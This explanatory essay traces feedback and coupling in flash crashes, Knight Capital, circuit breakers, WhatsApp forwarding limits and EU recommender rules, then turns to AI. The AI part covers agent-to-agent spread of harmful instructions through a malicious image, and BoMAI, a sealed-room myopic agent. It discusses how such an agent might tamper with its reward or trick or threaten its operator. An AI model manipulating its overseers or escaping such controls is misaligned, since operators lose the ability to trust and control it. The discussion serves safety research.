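Tracing the links backwards shows what a part depends on instead of what it affects. If every part has k causes and each contributes a fraction g, the causes n links back together contribute (kg)ⁿ. If kg is 0.9, causes 22 or more links back account for about a tenth of the total. As with the trade in Carteret, the horizon doesn't limit these earlier causes.

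The model assumes that all parts are identical and respond at the same speed, and that no two links lead to the same place. It leaves out reactions that can oppose a disturbance, as when a falling price attracts buyers, and people's ability to cut a link by switching off a program. It also leaves out changes in coupling, such as those on 6 May 2010, when prices fell steeply only once buyers had become scarce. So the model can show how the quantities combine, but it can't predict any particular crash.

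### Measuring coupling in a real market

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated a close relative of kg for the E-mini. They assumed that price changes arrive at the rate

μ + bβ × Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the rate of changes prompted by outside news and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier price change. Every change makes further changes more likely for a while, and β sets how quickly that influence fades. The branching ratio, b, is the average number of further changes that one change directly triggers. It plays the role of kg, while 1/β plays the role of the response time.

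If the branching ratio b is below one, each price change prompted by news leads on average to 1/(1 − b) changes, including itself, and b is the share of all changes that come from feedback. Filimonov and Sornette found that news accounted for about 70 per cent of price changes in 1998 but less than 30 per cent from 2007. This means b rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7, and the average total for each change prompted by news rose from about 1.4 to more than 3.3.

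These figures suggest that the market became more tightly coupled to itself while usually staying below the threshold of one. They are less reliable than they look because the method assumes that news arrives at a steady rate within each window of 10 to 30 minutes, so it may count a burst of news as feedback. The records were also accurate only to the nearest second, and during the flash crash the price changed as many as 194 times in one second. Filimonov and Sornette spread such changes randomly across the second and found in tests on simulated data that this caused little error.

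### Links that nobody has drawn

Both models require the links to be known, but the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around links that nobody has noticed. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) classifies systems by two properties. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, and operators have little chance to delay, reorder or replace anything. In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways that designers and operators didn't anticipate.

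Perrow argues that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents that no amount of care can prevent. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, although they may be very rare. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough that engineers can understand how it fails even if they can't stop it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one.

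His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

Tight coupling corresponds to a high kg and a short response time. Complexity has no counterpart in the rounds model because it concerns links missing from the diagram. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than from the premiums themselves. It hired more traders, employed fewer property inspectors, and encouraged the inspectors to accept risky buildings to bring in more premiums to trade. More fires and explosions followed, a link few people would have included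 in a causal diagram of a quick currency trade.

Critics dispute how much the theory can predict. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it covers very few accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. The poor definitions are a serious problem for anyone who wants to classify a system before it fails. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that some systems classed as complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear weapons, have very low accident rates. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which does tend to make a system more complex. Engineers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling, and air traffic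 control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling.

Perrow became somewhat less pessimistic after the year 2000, when many people had expected date errors in computer programs to cause failures around the world. Extensive repairs beforehand prevented most of the trouble. Many failures still occurred, in cash machines and power plants for example, but they stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. A single plant or trading network may be tightly coupled internally but only loosely linked to everything else.

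Financial markets are a good test of where such a system ends. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, concluded from 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties. In one of their cases, dormant code at the American trading firm Knight Capital began running on 1 August 2012 and sent millions of mistaken orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Other traders received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

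Min and Borch criticise Perrow for treating systems as largely isolated from their surroundings. They also argue that a firm's safety practices can make a market less stable. The flash crash is a plausible example, since each firm that paused its programs protected itself but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

### Crashes that last less than a second

If fast coupling is dangerous, it should leave traces on timescales too short for people to react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for such traces in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted an event whenever a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day, and published the same count in a journal in 2013.

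The sizes of events lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor. The fit broke down when the data included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

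Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders choose strategies that react to the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small and many traders end up using the same strategy by coincidence. With 1,000 traders who each hold two strategies, the formulas give these typical imbalances between buying and selling:

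| Past movements used (m) | Distinct strategies | Typical imbalance, in orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 200–290 |
| 13 | 16,384 | about 31 |

The traders are about as harmless as people tossing coins when they use many strategies, but when they use only eight, they behave like a few large traders without any coordination. Scale can therefore come from traders acting alike as well as from their size.

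Single orders may be a simpler explanation for the data. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,529 such events in large American shares during 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 per cent. In 40 to 45 per cent, one order alone moved it far enough to pass the 0.8 per cent threshold, and a person could have sent that order. In the rounds model, such an event is a large u hitting a thin order book, and it needs only one round.

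Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended this work to 100 frequently traded shares in each of two later years, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best bid and the best ask tended to widen before an event began, and most events came just after the market opened or closed, when fewer orders are waiting. They conclude that a shortage of orders explains these events better than a chain of reactions does. The increase from 2014 to 2021 is weak evidence about machines, because 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a buying frenzy.

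This is the stronger explanation for most of the small events, though it isn't settled. Both later studies come from the same research group. The 2017 data were accurate only to the nearest second, and the newer data lacked full order books. A single large order could also start a chain that doesn't appear in the records.

Coupling looks more important when many shares crash together. Braun and colleagues found eight crashes in one second on 10 December 2008, all in the shares of six energy companies. In *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, Turiel and Aste (2022) found that small groups of simultaneous crashes mostly involve rarely traded shares, while large groups centre on big, heavily traded ones. They see the larger events as different in kind, reflecting shocks that spread through the system.

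A fast crash can do less harm than a slow one. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* points out that markets had recovered within minutes from every flash crash up to that time, while the slower crisis of 2008 nearly brought down the global financial system. A short response time can speed up recovery as well as collapse.

### Larger, faster and denser networks of AI

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI to change networks in three ways, each matching a quantity in the rounds model. Networks can become larger because software is easy to copy. Response times can shrink because AI systems act quickly. Each system may also have more links, because general-purpose systems can deal with many kinds of partner.

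They use the 2010 flash crash to illustrate how automated systems can get caught in a feedback loop too fast for people to interrupt, and infer that systems with more fast-moving AI agents may be less stable. The rounds model supports that inference only when kg is above one. Below that, faster reactions end the disturbance sooner.

Some of their other examples involve language models directly. In one small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was steady, each rewrite kept about 94 per cent of what was left, which might look acceptable to someone checking a single step.

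In one study, a single malicious image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled every round, twenty rounds would be enough to reach a million, and none of those agents would need a goal that lasted beyond its current conversation.

Hammond and colleagues also worry that if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, those agents may all make the same mistake at once, like Johnson's crowded traders. So far the evidence comes mostly from small, abstract games and simple learning programs, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

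### Four fast cases and a slow cheese

The next table compares the four cases with an invented one, in which someone ages a wheel of hard cheese for two years and cares only about how it tastes at the end. Nobody aimed to cause the flash crash, so its column describes the high-frequency traders who took part.

| | Trade in Carteret | Flash crash | Viral video | Ranked feed | Aged cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
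| **Horizon** | milliseconds | seconds | one day | seconds or minutes | two years |
| **Response time** | microseconds to milliseconds | milliseconds for programs, minutes for people | minutes to hours per reshare | minutes for one user's feed, longer for retraining | days to weeks |
| **Coupling** | strong between markets in the same shares | strong, and briefly self-reinforcing | usually weak, occasionally above the tipping point | strong through the shared model | weak |
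| **Scale** | small orders, but many similar firms | a sale larger than all waiting buy orders | depends on whether a huge account joins in | one system for all users | one wheel |
| **Dependence** | prices, links and clocks in distant cities | other traders' readiness to buy | choices of strangers in many countries | recorded reactions of millions | milk, mould, temperature, humidity |
| **Effects** | share prices, other investors' costs | hundreds of shares, Canadian markets | what strangers see and share | whom people follow, what publishers post | one shelf and a little electricity |
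| **Control incentives** | own prices and place in the queue | own holdings and prices | the post, early likes, anyone who might share it | the next reaction, or more if training rewards later results | conditions in the cellar |

The cheese has the longest horizon, more than 12 billion times the five milliseconds of the invented New York trade, but the narrowest footprint. Suppose a disturbance takes a month to pass from the cellar to anything outside it, and kg is 0.1. The total reaches 1.11u over two years and would still be 1.11u over two centuries. A bonsai grower who plans forty years ahead has a similarly narrow footprint, because pruning a small tree affects little besides the tree.

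The ageing cheese has a narrow footprint, but it still depends slightly on a regional power grid if the cellar needs electricity. The milk depended on a herd and its feed, but those influences ended before the ageing began. Scale also matters, because a million such wheels would need a dairy industry.

The cheese is a weaker counterexample on control, because two years is long enough to buy a generator, fit better locks or take over the building next door. Suppose the wheel is worth £400 and there is a 2 per cent chance that a power cut will ruin it. Removing that risk is worth at most £8, so the owner won't buy a generator. With a thousand wheels, removing the risk is worth up to £8,000, and buying a generator makes sense. An owner who wanted to maximise the wheel's chance of survival regardless of expense would be more like the person who has to wait a trillion years to bite an apple, and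 could find a use for almost any resource.

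## What has confined short-horizon systems in practice?

Exchanges and platforms have mostly either loosened coupling, by slowing or blocking the links between parts of a system, or limited scale, by capping how much any one participant can do. Nobody has tried to make markets safer by shortening the horizon of a trade that lasts five milliseconds, because there is almost nothing left to shorten.

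| Measure | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | stops trading in one security or a whole market for a set time | coupling |
| Price band | blocks trades too far from the recent average price | coupling |
| Speed bump | delays incoming messages by a fraction of a second | coupling |
| Frequent batch auction | collects orders for a short interval and fills them together at one price | coupling |
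| Order limit | caps the size or price of a single order | scale |
| Position limit | caps a trader's total holding | scale |
| Kill switch | cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones | scale |

### Pauses and price bands

The best-known case for stopping a market is the five-second pause in E-mini futures trading in 2010. Prices steadied right afterwards, though buyers might have been about to arrive anyway. In February 2011, the CFTC released recommendations from its joint committee with the SEC. That April, the exchanges proposed price bands for individual shares, which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

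The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how these bands work during the trading day. A share's reference price is its average price over the previous five minutes. Large companies' shares must normally trade within 5 per cent of the reference price, and most other shares within 10 per cent, with wider bands for shares that cost $3 or less. At a reference price of $25, a 5 per cent band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

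In the flash crash, a 5 per cent band around Accenture's earlier price of $39.98 would have prevented any trade below $37.98, including the trades at one cent. But the reference price follows the market, so a share can still lose half its value in an afternoon. The bands mainly slow the fall, which gives slower buyers time to respond.

In 2025, shares and funds reached the edge of their permitted price bands 97,195 times, and only 10,763 of those led to a trading pause. In the other 89 per cent, traders filled or cancelled the orders at the edge within 15 seconds. Shares above $3 in companies outside the main indices made up 41 per cent of all securities but about 65 per cent of the pauses, even though their bands are twice as wide as those of large companies. This fits the view that sudden price moves often come from a shortage of waiting orders. The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded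 that the bands needed no adjustment, but we can't tell from its counts how prices would have behaved without them.

South Korea's exchange also uses a narrower pause called a sidecar. If futures on the KOSPI 200 share index fall by at least 5 per cent for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in shares for five minutes. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that this happened on 23 November 2026, for the second session in a row. A sidecar acts on the link through which automated traders can pass a fall in futures on to shares.

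A full trading halt cuts every link at once. On 29 July 2026, the exchange stopped trading in all KOSPI shares for 20 minutes after the index fell more than 8 per cent, the eighth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors were selling because they doubted that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off, and a 20-minute pause couldn't resolve that doubt. The repeated halts show that a halt doesn't prevent the next fall, although the falls might have been worse without them.

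American regulators have now had to write rules for overnight trading too. The main exchanges planned to begin it at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trades on existing private venues made up only 0.8 per cent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, so there will probably be few waiting orders overnight.

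The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider bands for these hours. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade before 7:45 p.m., and run from 20 per cent below the lower price to 20 per cent above the higher one. If those prices are $40 and $44, the share can trade anywhere from $32 to $52.80 overnight. Hitting a band doesn't trigger an automatic pause, but the exchange that lists the share can halt it, and it then stays halted for the rest of the night session.

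The new hours also link the American and Tokyo markets more closely. When American shares crashed in May 2010, the Tokyo exchange was closed. In winter, the American overnight session runs from 11 a.m. to 6 p.m. Tokyo time, so a fall in Tokyo can reach American exchanges within seconds instead of waiting until morning in America.

### When a halt speeds up selling

Traders can see a halt coming. Suppose an investor must sell shares by the end of the day to repay a debt, and would need an emergency loan costing £600 if a halt closed the market first. Selling immediately costs £100. If the chance of a closure is 5 per cent, waiting costs £30 on average, so the investor waits. As prices approach the threshold for a halt and the chance rises to 50 per cent, waiting costs £300 on average, so the investor sells. If many investors reason this way, their sales push the price to the threshold, which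 economists call the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model the effect mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a price near the threshold becomes more volatile and more likely to reach it than it would be without the rule.

China seemed to provide a real example of the magnet effect in January 2016. Its new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. After the pause, a further fall of two percentage points would lock in anyone who still wanted to sell. The rule closed the market early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, so the magnet effect can't explain the whole fall. American shares hit a 7 per cent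 threshold four times in March 2020 but never reached the next one, at 13 per cent. The wider gap may have helped, but two episodes in different countries aren't enough to tell.

Pauses can also break useful links between prices. On 24 August 2015, American price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, compared with an average of 43 a day in 2025. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they can't do this safely if the fund or the shares might stop trading before they finish. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned, so investors who sold those funds lost money partly because the usual link had failed.

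### Knight Capital's missing limit

Order limits, position limits and kill switches restrain individual firms rather than whole markets. The Knight Capital accident of 2012 showed how costly their absence can be. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated that program, so some customers' orders started it again.

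The old program had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the system in 2005 and never retested the program. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, the program kept sending new orders to the market even after those orders had been filled.

The result was more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares per trade. Almost none of the orders would have looked dangerous on its own, so a cap on order size would have achieved little. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

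Knight did have a position limit of $2 million on the account where these trades accumulated. But it hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. If the positions grew evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by

6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ 2.5 million dollars per second.

A working limit would have stopped the orders in under a second. If losses were proportional to positions, this would have cut Knight's loss from more than $460 million to about $140,000.

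People were too slow to do the same job. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits, gave no alerts and fell behind during heavy trading. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and this activated the old program there too. A kill switch would have let them stop the orders first and look for the cause afterwards. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

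The SEC adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to block orders exceeding preset limits. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that Knight paid $12 million to settle charges of violating it. One accident can't show how many others such limits prevent, because blocked orders rarely make the news. But the calculation gives good reason to expect the limits to help a lot when one firm's program runs out of control.

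Limits on each firm don't cap the combined trading of many firms acting alike. A thousand firms could each stay within a $2 million limit and together sell $2 billion of shares on the same signal. A kill switch can make a market worse for others, as firms' own pauses did on 6 May 2010. It also doesn't sell the unwanted shares a firm already holds, so a firm that uses one late may still face a large loss.

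### Making a microsecond worthless

A speed bump briefly delays orders arriving at an exchange. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending messages through about 60 km of coiled optical fibre. Messages leave the coil in the same sequence they entered, so the fastest trader is still first, but the delay lets the exchange update some waiting orders before that trader can reach their old prices. Some other speed bumps delay only the orders that would trade against a quote, giving the quote's owner time to cancel it. This protects market makers, but the price an investor saw may be gone by the time their order arrives.

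Frequent batch auctions, which Budish and colleagues proposed, go further by removing most of the profit from winning the race. In the earlier trade in Carteret, the winner made ten dollars by buying 1,000 SPY shares at a stale $130.01 and reselling them at $130.02. An exchange using batch auctions might instead collect orders for 100 milliseconds and then fill them all at a single price.

If the news arrives halfway through the interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel, so being a microsecond slower than the other firms no longer matters. If the market maker forgets to cancel and nine firms each try to buy the 1,000 shares, they want 9,000 shares at $130.01 but only 1,000 are for sale. The firms then compete on price instead of speed, since each gains by offering more until the price reaches $130.02, where reselling yields no profit. The market maker receives that higher price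 because everyone in the auction trades at the same price.

A faster link would still pay if the news arrived just before the interval ended. If one firm is a microsecond faster than another, its order makes the auction and the other's misses it only when the news falls within a particular one-microsecond window. The chance of that is

1 microsecond / 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 100,000.

The expected value of the advantage is therefore at most a hundredth of a cent per opportunity, compared with ten dollars when the exchange processes orders one by one. The firm may still make trades that last only milliseconds, but it has much less reason to build another chain of microwave towers.

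Batch auctions don't make trades depend on fewer places. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, news from the far side of the world has time to reach New Jersey between auctions, so each one can reflect more distant events than a race lasting microseconds. Investors also wait 50 milliseconds on average, which hardly matters to a pension fund but may matter to a trader who needs to buy on two exchanges at the same time.

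Practical evidence on batch auctions is limited. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors' trading costs would fall by 17 per cent if a new design eliminated the races, but this estimate isn't based on a trial of batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches several seconds apart for years, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges that sell fast connections also have a commercial reason to keep speed valuable.

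### Five chats at a time

WhatsApp faced a similar problem with rumours, which people could forward to many group chats with a few taps. After false rumours contributed to mob killings in India in 2018, the company limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that were at least five forwards from their original sender. WhatsApp can't read these encrypted messages, but it can enforce the limit with a counter attached to each one.

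The effect depends on how badly people want to share the message. Suppose each chat has 50 members, everyone who forwards a message uses the full allowance, and nobody sees the same message twice. If one reader in 500 forwards a dull message, and one in 50 forwards an alarming one, the average number of new forwarders for each existing one is:

| Limit | Dull message | Alarming message |
|---|---|---|
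| 20 chats | 2 | 20 |
| 5 chats | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 chat | 0.1 | 1 |

A limit of five stops the dull message from spreading indefinitely but only slows the alarming one. Starting from one person, the alarming message takes five rounds to reach a million forwarders in a single round under the looser limit, and nine under the limit of five. Even a limit of one leaves it at the tipping point. Users can also get around the limit by forwarding again or copying the text.

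*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion by combining a model of how diseases spread with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed messages considerably but didn't stop highly viral ones. WhatsApp later reported that its 2020 limit cut highly forwarded messages by 70 per cent. The figure doesn't separate rumours from useful messages, such as flood warnings or offers of help, and the counter slows both equally.

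Prompts are a smaller obstacle to sharing. In 2020, Twitter began asking people who hadn't opened an article whether they wanted to read it before sharing it, and reported that people then opened articles 40 per cent more often. Before that year's American election, it also began showing users who tapped "retweet" a screen that invited them to add a comment. Sharing fell by about 20 per cent overall. Many of the added comments were only a word long, and Twitter dropped the extra step in December.

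A 20 per cent reduction in sharing can greatly limit the spread of a post near the tipping point. In the campaigner's example, cutting new shares per share by a fifth, from 1.1 to 0.88, keeps the total from ever passing 834, when it would otherwise exceed 100,000 within 48 rounds. But most posts are already far below the tipping point and wouldn't spread widely even without the prompt. We also can't tell from Twitter's overall figure whether the prompt reduced sharing of the most contagious posts by as much as a fifth.

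### Europe's rules for recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates ranking systems directly. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to society. These larger platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

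None of these rules sets a horizon. A feed without profiling could be chronological, but it could also show everyone the most popular posts, which would still depend on millions of other people's clicks. Either feed would affect only the users who chose it. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is another reason for caution, because switching off X's ranking didn't reverse the change in people's views associated with switching it on. Risk assessments could lead to deeper changes, such as less weight on replies or fewer notifications, but the law leaves platforms some choice about how to reduce a risk.

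Enforcement has been slow. In December 2023, the European Commission opened a case against X that covered its recommender system, among other things. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, but the fine concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers, not the recommender. In January 2026, it extended its investigation of the recommender to cover X's move to a system based on Grok, the company's AI model.

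The Commission went further with TikTok in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law, naming endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It suggested effective screen breaks and changes to the recommender. Breaks would limit how many recommendations a user sees in one sitting, while giving less weight to the next few minutes of viewing would change the recommender's objective. A preliminary finding doesn't oblige the company to make either change, so it provides no evidence yet about their effects.

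Courts can act on narrower points. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands keep a feed that isn't based on profiling, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled one. The order made an existing choice last longer, but the court did not test whether users or the wider public would be better off.

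### An AI in a sealed room

Platforms can't put their users behind a wall, but a developer could try to do so with an AI system. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. In each episode, the agent tries to maximise

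r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m,

where m is the number of steps in the episode. Rewards from later episodes count for nothing.

If the operator presses the button to leave, the computer immediately ends the episode and sets all remaining rewards to zero. The door opens only after that. The next episode begins when an operator returns and the door locks again. The agent can affect the outside world through what the operator does after leaving, but by then it can no longer gain any reward for that episode.

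The design needs both the short horizon and the seal:

| | Only this episode's reward counts | Later episodes' rewards count too |
|---|---|---|
| **Sealed room** | Outside events can't raise the reward | The agent could persuade the operator to do something outside that raises later rewards |
| **Internet connection** | The agent could change something outside and benefit before the episode ends | Both routes are available |

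In an eight-hour episode, an agent on the internet would have plenty of time to hire someone to threaten the operator. In a causal diagram, sealing the room removes paths that leave it and return during the episode, and the short horizon removes paths that return later. Context swapping and MONA also try to remove rewards for later influence, but neither blocks influence that returns within a single step or episode.

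BoMAI therefore has no incentive to control anything outside the room, but it still depends on the outside world and affects it. The operator draws on years of outside experience to judge an answer, and carrying out that answer might change a great deal.

### What the proof assumes

The wall doesn't help if the agent is wrong about how its rewards work. BoMAI learns by comparing many models of the world with its experience. In one model, its reward is the number the operator types; in another, it is whatever number the computer's memory finally contains. Both models fit the past perfectly if nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into arranging some tampering after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee reassuring behaviour.

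Their remedy is to favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Before seeing any evidence, BoMAI gives each model a weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of memory cells available during the episode and β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If β is 0.1, it starts with a ten-billionth. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens doesn't need to keep track of outside events during the episode, so it should have an advantage.

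The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Assume that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. With enough experience, its favourite model then predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately.
2. With a severe enough memory penalty, the favourite model will very probably end up needing no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model needs.
3. Assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events can raise the current episode's reward needs more memory than that.
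4. The favourite model therefore can't be one of those, so an agent planning with it sees no benefit in changing the outside world.

The probability of this result approaches one as β approaches zero. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. It guarantees that BoMAI eventually stops seeing a benefit in outside influence, but does not establish when. For the period before that, the researchers argue informally that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

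The assumption about memory is the hardest to judge. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simple simulated tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries and measured memory by the width of its largest layer. Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks. The width was 8 for a pendulum task with 3 variables and 400 for a walking robot task with 24. But it was 1,600 for a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, so width partly reflects a task's difficulty as well as its number of variables.

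The researchers call this evidence preliminary. A closer test would compare a small environment with a larger one that contains it, as the outside world contains the room. The 2021 version also penalises the number of internal states a model uses, because a model could otherwise store information there instead of in its memory cells.

BoMAI can't run on any real computer. Its list of possible descriptions of the world has to be enormous to guarantee that it includes the true one. For example, the list might contain every function that a computer could calculate. There are more possible strings of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe, and a full description of the world would surely need far more than 300 bits. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that engineers could one day add the same safeguards to a practical system,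 but the proof wouldn't automatically apply to it.

### What the wall costs

The proposed room blocks every known way for information to get out. The researchers think a country or a large company could afford to build it. A larger drawback is that the agent couldn't search the internet, run a laboratory or see how customers react to its software during the first hour. The operator could bring in documents and test results between episodes, but each exchange with the world would take at least one episode. That might matter little for a mathematical proof, but an agent controlling a power grid would need a continuous connection to the grid, so it couldn't work from a sealed room.

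BoMAI also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe kind of failure, because people could discover the mistake and try again. One suggestion is to ask the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. In another, two agents debate in front of the operator and both lose if the door opens early. These checks could help, but being able to try again is much less reassuring if the faulty answer was a medical treatment that thousands of people have already received.

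The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The researchers reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. That works if the operator recognises the danger, but an operator who believes the agent's plan is useful has good reason to carry it out.

Running many copies would make this more serious. A company could build a thousand sealed rooms, each with its own agent and operator, and none of the agents would gain anything from events outside. But if the agents all gave the same mistaken investment advice on the same morning, the operators could still leave the rooms and place a thousand similar orders.
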